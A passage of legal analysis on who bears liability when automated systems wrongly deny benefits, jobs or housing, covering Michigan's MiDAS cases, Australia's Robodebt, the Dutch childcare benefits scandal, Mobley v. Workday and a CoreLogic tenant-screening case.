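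Lawson did not find CSG or FAST liable. He also refused to rule for the plaintiffs, because the parties disputed whether the plaintiffs had received or read the forms. He dismissed one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, who had received an adequate questionnaire before MiDAS existed and whose case people had handled.

### Qualified immunity and the supervisors' victory in 2023

The agency's supervisors relied on qualified immunity, so the plaintiffs had to show a violation of clearly established law. An earlier case does not need identical facts, but it has to give a reasonable official fair warning that the conduct was unlawful. A court can also grant immunity because the law was unclear, without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution.

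Moffett-Massey and Geskey won this way in June 2023, by a two-to-one vote. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the case had changed since 2019. Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, so only four individual claims remained. None of the four was still receiving benefits when the agency accused her, and the state did not take her money until months or years later. In Sutton's view, the plaintiffs therefore received fraud notices and a right to appeal before they lost any property. They had found no earlier case clearly establishing that this procedure was inadequate.

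Batchelder thought the majority had the timing wrong. In her view, each woman lost something when the agency declared her guilty, disqualified her from benefits and imposed a debt. The appeal came afterwards, so the vague questionnaire was the only process she received before the loss. Batchelder's account better matches how the debts worked, because interest grew whether or not the state had collected anything. The notices support Sutton's account, because they said the decision would become final only if the person did not protest within 30 days.

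Sutton insisted that technology had "nothing to do with it" and that he would have decided the same way if staff had done everything by hand. He agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program decide what people had intended or to average their income. But in his view, the officials could not be personally liable for defects that nobody had connected to them.

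The officials had therefore failed to defend themselves by claiming ignorance of the software, but succeeded by pointing to the lack of a close precedent. Batchelder scathingly compared the director's testimony to that of Sergeant Schultz, the guard in a television comedy who says he sees nothing and knows nothing. She would have let a jury decide whether to believe the director.

Qualified immunity usually does not protect companies. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, though in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) the Court allowed a private lawyer to claim it for work on a city's investigation. Lawson treated FAST as having only the good-faith defence. If that is right, the people who approved the forms could avoid a trial while the company that built the system still had to face one.

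### How the money claims ended

The 2023 decision left open whether the forms violated the Constitution and noted that the claims against the contractors, CSG and FAST, were still pending. It is unclear whether those claims later ended in a settlement, a dismissal or a judgment. Neither appeal decided whether a vendor had to pay, so *Cahoo* is good authority for letting such a claim proceed but much weaker authority for holding a vendor liable.

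Other lawsuits did more for the people MiDAS had accused. In the settlement of *Zynda v. Arwood*, which sought only changes for the future, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the system's fraud findings. Cahoo had her finding reconsidered because of that settlement. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer detected a discrepancy.

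The money came from *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in state court. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency under the Michigan constitution's due process clause. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline for giving notice of their claims ran from when the state took their money, not when it sent the fraud notices. The late seizures therefore helped these plaintiffs preserve their claims, although late seizures hurt the four women in the federal case in 2023.

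In July 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could recover damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves the remedy to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate one. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

*Bauserman* made the deployer pay without anyone having to work out what FAST had coded or what CSG had foreseen. For the injured person, such a claim is simpler than one against the vendor. But the ruling depended on a state court's reading of a state constitution, and people in other states may not have an equivalent claim. Taxpayers also had to cover whatever the state could not recover from its suppliers.

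### Contractors who follow federal orders

Federal contractors have a separate defence. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes in the Missouri River that a landowner said had washed away part of his land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out work that Congress had validly authorised. Contractors have since described this protection as a share of the government's immunity.

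The Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees said the company had forced them to clean and had paid people in a voluntary work programme $1 a day. GEO replied that it had done what its federal contract required, and when the trial judge disagreed, it tried to appeal before the trial. The Supreme Court held that GEO had to wait, because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial.

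This puts federal vendors at a practical disadvantage compared with officials. Moffett-Massey and Geskey could appeal as soon as Lawson denied them qualified immunity, and they never had to testify before a jury. A federal AI vendor with a *Yearsley* defence may have to go through the whole case, including the evidence about how its system works, before it can appeal. The defence also requires valid authority, so an agency could not protect a vendor by ordering it to build something unconstitutional.

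A related rule from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) lets a manufacturer of military equipment avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch after a crash. The warning condition discourages suppliers from hiding what they know, but it covers only known dangers, so a manufacturer that has never tested for a fault has nothing to disclose and can still use the defence.

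## Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Michigan's unemployment agency could argue with its contractors over who had designed what. In Australia and the Netherlands, government departments designed their own systems for recovering benefits and ran them with their own staff, so the people who said they had not known were ministers, department heads and civil servants. Testing their claims took public inquiries with powers to demand documents and question witnesses.

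### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview. The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual totals their employers had sent to the tax office. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the annual total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

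Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$13,000 in total, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The software spreads her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,600, plus a 10 percent penalty, although she owes nothing. Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

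Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Averaging annual income works for someone on a steady salary, but many benefit recipients have irregular work. The Royal Commission's expert on the subject points out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Human Services had rarely used averaging before, and often did so with the recipient's agreement. Its compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted recipients and employers before raising a debt. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with minimal staff time. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, leaving off the compliance division's phone number so that people would use the website. The department asked about earnings from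 up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

Only about 40 percent of people made contact during the 2015 pilots, so managers could have predicted that the software would average most people's income. By late January 2017, it had averaged the income of 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system. Seeing the flaw required no technical training, because the formula was little more than division by 26.

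### Who had the legal advice

Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for its policy and legality. The two departments received the lawyers' advice at different times.

| Date | Advice on averaging | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | In-house lawyers: it did not fit the legislation | Social Services | The department warned Human Services that the law would have to change |
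| January 2017 | An in-house lawyer: it was acceptable "as a last resort" | Social Services | Officials used it to reassure the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz, in a draft: it was not permissible | Social Services | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors: it had no basis in statute | Human Services | The department sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
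| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General: it could not prove a debt without other evidence | Human Services | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, said Human Services had sometimes asked for advice on data matching and never received any, while Social Services had advice and did not hand it over, according to SBS. Human Services later kept the Solicitor-General's opinion from Social Services for six weeks, Lawyers Weekly reports. The departments withheld this information even though they belonged to the same government and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

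But Human Services could learn what the 2014 advice said without having a copy. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, Social Services raised the need for new legislation several times in January and February 2015. Human Services repeated the warning in a briefing paper for two ministers. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed that paper on February 20 and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legal changes. By March 3 the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

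The departments also avoided a definitive ruling. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside several Robodebt debts, and one member decided in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The department corrected the individual files and did not appeal. Because nobody published these first-level decisions, other people with the same problem could not find them. When a woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the lawsuit before a judge could rule on averaging. This was a form of cultivated ignorance, because officials knew the objection well but kept it from becoming a decision that would bind them.

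The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have exposed the problem in 2017. Officials first gave him only the new, favourable advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, they produced the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. He reported that the system followed the law, and ministers then cited his report to answer critics. Only a small group knew better, and the report gave everyone else an apparently independent reason to believe the scheme was legal.

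### What ministers and officials said they did not know

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) named all six and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not.

Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, was one of the two. In February 2015 he told officials at Social Services that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He then removed the references to averaging from the Cabinet document and added the claim that nothing would change. The other was Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services. She told the Royal Commission that she had learned only in January 2017 that the scheme used averaging, but the commission did not believe her, according to InQueensland (2023). The NACC thought that Withnell's deception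 had misled her for a while in 2015, but that she probably found out soon after Cabinet approved the scheme. It found that she then intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

The two inquiries disagreed about Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services. She had read the February warning but said she did not notice that it was missing from the Cabinet proposal. Her department had about 34,000 staff and 58 measures in that year's budget, and she said she was concentrating on the costs. The Royal Commission called this an "extraordinary oversight" for someone so experienced and concluded that she had knowingly stayed silent. The NACC believed her, partly because Finn Pratt, her counterpart at Social Services, had missed the same thing and nobody had accused him of deceiving Cabinet. That is a reasonable argument for her honesty, but it also means that the head of the department responsible for legality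 did not notice the warning was gone.

Morrison also said that he had relied on his officials. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the legal position had reversed in a few weeks, and raised the possibility that he had "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", which would be close to wilful blindness. The NACC accepted that he had seen no inconsistency. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and ministers treated a department head's signature as a guarantee that officials had settled any legal questions. The NACC added that if Morrison had asked, the officials working on the proposal would probably have reassured him, because by then they had persuaded themselves that the scheme was legal.

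Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had informed him that averaging was a long-established practice, and the commission rejected this as untrue. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he says the NACC's new findings show his account was true. They support him only in part, because the NACC found that staff had long averaged incomes as a last resort but expressly left open whether anyone had told him so before Cabinet met.

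Later ministers had less excuse, because by 2017 newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The Royal Commission thought Christian Porter should at least have told his department to show him its legal advice. Stuart Robert publicly defended the scheme while he waited for the Solicitor-General's advice. He explains in InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) that his personal doubts might have been wrong and that a minister has to uphold government policy. The Royal Commission found that he had gone further and cited statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

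### What the Australian inquiries led to

The government settled its court cases before any judge heard evidence about who knew what. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained over 958,000 documents, questioned 115 witnesses, and found a good deal of such evidence.

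That evidence helped the victims get more compensation. In 2020 the government had agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. The first settlement added about $112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission reported, the victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the new agreement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement totals $548.5 million.

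SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Most of that is debts the government should never have raised. Compensation for harm accounts for about $587 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The second settlement will pay about 125,000 registered claimants an average of $3,800 each. The scheme left some people without food, and SBS News also links it to suicides. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* put the class action at about 450,000 people, so most of them will apparently get nothing from the second settlement. Anyone who missed the registration deadline is excluded. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments by March 2027, but people who chose individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

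Individuals have faced much milder consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the civil service's code of conduct, found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code. It could penalise only those still in the public service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that the public service commissioner could investigate former department heads and make disciplinary findings against officials who had left.

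The NACC at first refused to investigate the six people referred to it. According to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, it argued that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions. The NACC's inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired judge reopened the matter. The findings came 32 months after the referrals.

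No prosecution will follow from the NACC's investigation. The commission said it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime, because courts cannot use key admissions that Withnell and Wilson made during the investigation. An inquiry that can compel people to talk uncovers more than the police could, but prosecutors may be unable to use what it finds. The Australian inquiries gave victims a detailed public account of what happened but no criminal trial.

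### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates, and checks the details later. Over more than a decade, it wrongly demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents who had made small mistakes or none, and it treated many of them as fraudsters.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. A civil servant reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewer received no explanation of the score. The reviewer might therefore have been unable to tell a parent what was wrong with her application. Because the training data came from staff judgments,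 the model's scores could also reproduce the staff's earlier suspicions.

Until October 2018, one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents had to be living in the country legally to qualify, but the tax administration could have checked that directly. The authority also objected to the tax administration storing the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens and using nationality to search for organised fraud.

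The model only selected whom to check. The all-or-nothing rule made a check ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and a mother who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the entire benefit for that year. Suppose she received €12,000 and had to contribute €1,500, but could document only €1,400. A proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit by a fifteenth, or €800, but the tax administration would have demanded back all €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this approach for years, but ruled in October 2019 that the law left room for a proportionate decision.

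Staff caused further harm that neither the model nor the law required. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used a childminding agency it suspected, before anyone had properly examined the families' own files. Officials often would not say which documents were missing, and they refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

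Without the model, many foreign parents would have avoided an unfair check, but those 300 families would still have lost their benefits because staff, not the model, had selected them. A proportionate repayment rule would have made many crushing debts small, but the selection would have been just as discriminatory. Most of the money parents lost seems to have depended on the repayment rule and how staff applied it, although the scandal is rightly famous as an example of algorithmic discrimination.

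Dutch officials also received unwelcome legal advice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly toward the 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in October 2020. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating parents.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, the tax administration, the parliament that had passed the harsh law, and the judges who had upheld it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. His party won the March 2021 election, and he led the next government too. A second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), also found that all three branches of the state had failed.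 It is probably accurate to blame so many institutions, but doing so makes it harder to hold anyone in particular to account.

### Who paid and who was punished

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the victims | The national treasury | The national treasury |
| Compensation | About $112 million, then a further $475 million | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
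| Political consequences | None directly, though the governing coalition lost the 2022 election | The government resigned, and its prime minister returned to office |
| Consequences for officials | Two findings of serious corrupt conduct, and 12 people in breach of the code of conduct | No criminal investigation, after a decision by prosecutors in January 2021 |
| Regulatory fines | None | €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 |
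| From a lawyer's warning to the end of the practice | Five years | About two and a half years |

By 2025 the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, so the basic payments alone come to at least €1.2 billion. The second fine concerned a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom the tax administration suspected of fraud. A ministry paid both fines with public money, which went back to the state.

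There is a good case that the two states kept their responsibility. Each admitted causing the harm and paid for it, without requiring victims to prove which official was at fault. Robodebt refunds reached about 381,000 people, whereas only three people in Arkansas received damages for the care they had lost. Both countries also later produced the explanation that recipients could not get at the time. Andrew Wilkie (2026), the Australian member of parliament who raised the alarm in 2016, calls the corruption findings "a rare moment of accountability", although he doubts that many people will be satisfied with them.

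The cost, however, has fallen on people who made none of the decisions. Taxpayers, including the victims, fund the compensation, and the Australian government that agreed to pay the $475 million had opposed the one that created Robodebt. A manager deciding whether to pass on unwelcome legal advice has little reason to worry about compensation that others will pay ten years later.

Others think no one was held responsible. The Australian Greens say in The Point (2026) that the scheme's architects "walked away scot-free", and the welfare council ACOSS (2026) calls the findings devastating for victims. One victim, Felicity de Somerville, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017. She calls the decision not to pursue criminal charges "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

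The critics are largely right about blame. The states remained responsible for compensation, but they paid it late and, in Australia, only in part. Prosecuting two retired officials would not have changed that, and it would have done little about the honest ignorance that the NACC found among people at the top. The Royal Commission's recommendations on Cabinet proposals may do more. A proposal must now include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, and the NACC reports that the government had implemented this by February 2026. Ministers can no longer say that their department never gave them the advice, although a minister with 51 proposals to get through may still not read it.

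## Scoring companies in hiring, housing and credit: who made the decision

The Australian and Dutch governments never disputed that they had made the decisions. Employers, landlords and lenders often buy a score or screening report from a specialist company, and the two can then disagree about which of them rejected an applicant. The vendor says it only supplied a tool, and the customer says it trusted the result. The Constitution rarely binds private companies, so rejected applicants in the United States usually sue for discrimination. Many bring disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, so companies gain little by pleading ignorance and the parties argue instead about what each company did.

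### Agency and proximate cause

Two legal tests can connect a vendor to a refusal. The agency test depends on whether the deployer handed part of its own job to the vendor. In law, an agent acts for another party, the principal, and under its control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, breaks this down into four elements in its section 1.01, and Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, applies them to hiring software:

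1. The employer shows that it wants the vendor to act for it, for instance by signing a contract and uploading its job advertisements.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf, which it does when it screens applicants for the employer's vacancies.
3. The employer has a right to control the vendor.
4. The vendor agrees, or simply does the work.

Only the third element causes much trouble. An employer that cannot see how the software ranks people can hardly direct the ranking.

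Proximate cause depends on how directly the vendor's act led to the refusal. A vendor can be its client's agent without meeting this test. For example, a recruitment firm that sends an employer a prejudiced note about a candidate is the employer's agent, but the note can't have caused a rejection if nobody read it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company, 600 of them under 40 and 400 aged 40 or over. The vendor's software passes 120 of the younger applicants (20 percent) and 40 of the older ones (10 percent) to a recruiter, who interviews half of each group. She treats the applicants she sees equally, but only 25 percent of them are older, compared with 40 percent of the original pool, and she can't learn this from their files. The software made the final decision on the 840 people she never saw, and she made it on the 80 she read about and declined to interview.

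### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and that every one of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He says another job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

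The federal laws that the plaintiff relied on in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* cover discrimination by race, age and disability, and they apply to employers. Each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In her July 2024 ruling on whether the case could proceed, Judge Lin held that a vendor is an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants (Lin, 2024). She relied partly on *Spirt*, a 1982 case about a company that administered pensions and used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The appeals court held the administrator liable because the employer had handed over responsibility for benefits. The court did not consider how the administrator calculated the payments, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person going through résumés.

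Workday's lawyers argued at the hearing that the phrase "any agent" makes employers answer for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. They cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under these laws. Lin said they had raised the argument too late, and she also rejected it on the merits. She reasoned that *Miller* protected people who have limited resources and whom an employer can discipline, and that neither description fits Workday.

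Lin also posed a hypothetical in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and does not tell the employers. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employers would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading, neither party would then be liable, because the employers did not know and the vendor was only a vendor. Lin thought Congress had included the word "agent" to close this gap. This is the clearest judicial statement so far of how two companies could both avoid responsibility, although the hypothetical goes well beyond anything Mobley has managed to plead against Workday. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims continue.

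Many software companies fall outside her test. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the company whose email program delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. Mobley's complaint describes software that itself recommends some applicants and rejects others, rather than only applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way." By this reasoning, as under the state action doctrine, the county's integrator is more exposed to liability than the developer of the document reader.

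In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed rejected applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join the age claim. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Workday objected that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes Lin's reply: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Some employers could switch the AI features on or off, according to a summary of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). In July Lin added features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, and let Workday exclude any customer that had received no scores or had never used the AI features to screen anyone.

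Workday had more success in 2026, though not on the main issue. In March, Lin ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In June, she considered claims under California's employment law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday argued its liability as an agent depended on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this because the California Supreme Court had held in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Applicants therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first, which would be close to impossible for someone rejected by 100 employers. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race discrimination claim and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because she had not given permission to add them.

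On July 6 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age law, according to Law360's timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She thought an appeal then would not bring the case closer to an end, Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports. That appears to be the latest significant ruling as of early December 2026. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company calls the claims false, according to the headline of ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

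### Who can see the test results

The plaintiffs need statistics to prove disparate impact. Workday's own bias tests and the applicants' records would help, but on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over either.

Judge Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered Workday's bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists her reasons: Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentions bias testing. Beeler replied that a company can tell the public that tests exist without giving up the right to keep the results secret.

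Under Workday's standard contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, including applicants' records (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Judge Beeler held that Workday therefore did not control the data. But when the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler urged both sides to resolve this between themselves.

The ruling on privilege is sound law, and it may encourage testing, since a company that feared having to publish every bad result might prefer not to test. Unfortunately, it also means that Workday can know how its product treats older applicants while 10,000 customers truthfully say they do not know. Workday limited access to the tests to people who needed them to give legal advice, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Houston Harbaugh. That presumably excludes an employer deciding whether to buy the software. The plaintiffs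 can still run their own analysis if they get the applicants' records, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts.

Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its workforce. Workday hires its own staff with the same tools, so the reports may show whether it had reason to suspect a problem.

### Chang's defence of the agent theory

Changes in federal law and policy outside the case also threatened Lin's ruling. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Chang expects vendors to argue that the agent theory is no longer valid now that the guidance has been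 withdrawn.

Chang answers that the theory never depended on it. Congress used the word "agent" without defining it, and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) that such a word keeps its common-law meaning, which the Restatement supplies. This is convincing, because a court that follows *Loper Bright* has to interpret the statute itself, and the statute includes the words "any agent".

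Chang's argument is harder to make on control. The employer cannot inspect Workday's method or supervise it in real time, so on a formal view it controls nothing and Workday is an independent contractor. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule any rejection. The Restatement also allows someone to be an agent when the principal has no right to direct their professional judgment, as with a lawyer or a doctor. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps the formal power but the vendor makes the decisions.

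Almost every customer can cancel a service, audit it and overrule it, so these powers are weak evidence of agency. A company can do all of this with its office cleaners, but few people would call a cleaning firm its agent. Under the Restatement, a principal should be able to give instructions as the work goes along, but an employer that wants Workday's software to give less weight to career gaps may have no setting for it. The comparison with a lawyer is also imperfect. The Restatement describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes loyalty to the principal. A lawyer owes loyalty to each client, but it is odd to say that Workday owes it to more than 10,000 employers, many of which compete for the same staff.

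Lin's reasoning makes this worse, because she distinguished *Miller* partly on the ground that Workday's customers do not control it tightly. Looser control makes it easier to get around *Miller* but harder to satisfy the Restatement. Lin avoided the difficulty by asking only whether employers had delegated a traditional function, a test she took from earlier discrimination cases. Chang wants to give the ruling a firmer basis in the Restatement, but that would require a showing of control that Lin's test did not. The theory can survive if courts require very little control, and Chang cites a federal appeals court's statement that a "minimal level of control" is enough to create an agency relationship.

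*Miller* remains a risk too. Most federal appeals courts agree with it that supervisors are not personally liable, although Chang calls Workday's reliance on it "a regional outlier". The appeals court that decided the case has not yet said whether *Miller*'s reasoning extends to companies.

In other cases a human reviews the system's recommendation, as when HiredScore's products suggest candidates to a recruiter who makes the choice. Chang considers the vendor an agent if recruiters almost always follow the suggestions, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. That seems right in principle, but it makes the vendor's legal status depend on its customers' habits. Workday could be an agent of a hurried employer but only a supplier to a careful one using the same product, and neither Workday nor the applicant would necessarily know which role it had. Chang suggests that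 applicants look for clues that recruiters defer to the product, such as marketing that promises to cut their screening time, or figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

Some applicants have instead sued under consumer reporting laws, which regulate businesses that compile files on people. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* did this in January 2026 against a company that ranks candidates for recruiters, and they did not have to argue that Eightfold was anyone's agent. California has also made agency easier to argue. Its October 2025 regulations define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. As Chang quotes it, the definition does not mention control. Chang treats the agreement between Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers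 as strong evidence for the agency theory, but their views are not independent. The regulators finished their work after Lin's ruling, and the lawyers are paid to argue Mobley's side.

Even if Chang is right about everything, the theory does not apply to a company that publishes a model for anyone to download and has no contract with the employer. Where it does apply, the applicant can sue a second party in addition to the employer, which stays liable for its own hiring.

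### The Connecticut landlord that trusted its screening report

Carmen Arroyo wanted a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her after an accident left him with a brain injury. In April 2016 WinnResidential, the company that managed the building, checked him with CrimSAFE, a criminal record search product from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager told Arroyo that her son could not move in.

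Arroyo didn't find out why until December. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and she got it dropped. She also complained to the state's human rights commission. WinnResidential answered that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Ten days after a commission hearing in June 2017, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. It also settled with Arroyo.

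She and a local housing group sued CoreLogic in 2018, claiming that rejecting people for criminal records disproportionately shut out Hispanic and Black applicants. CoreLogic won on these claims after a ten-day trial. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. It also dismissed the housing group from the case, because spending money to oppose a company's product did not give the group the right to sue.

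The trial evidence showed how much of CrimSAFE the landlord controlled:

- which kinds of offence counted, and whether a charge without a conviction was enough
- how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges
- which employees could see the full record
- the message that appeared with a result, and the wording of any rejection letter
- whether to investigate further, and whether to accept the applicant

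The third of these settings undermines the landlord's plea. CrimSAFE shows every user the full record by default, but WinnResidential had changed that so its on-site staff saw only that a record existed. Its executives worried that commissions would influence leasing agents. That is a respectable motive, and they were not trying to avoid bad news, but the staff's ignorance was entirely avoidable because senior managers could open the record. The message on the screen told staff to "verify the applicability of these records", which the person who turned Mikhail away could not do without seeing them.

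The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to make a home "unavailable" because of race or national origin. The trial judge had first asked whether the Act covered a company like CoreLogic. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said the judge should not have started there, since the Act excludes no class of defendant and not being the landlord is no defence. Arroyo's problem was proximate cause. The Supreme Court held in *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017) that a claimant under the Act must show a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury, not just that the injury was foreseeable. Liability generally stops at the first step after what the defendant did. CoreLogic supplied a tool, and WinnResidential then chose the settings, selected the relevant records and refused the application, so the refusal came several steps later.

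Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law lets companies report charges less than seven years old, and that requiring them to withhold lawful information because a landlord might misuse it would extend liability too far.

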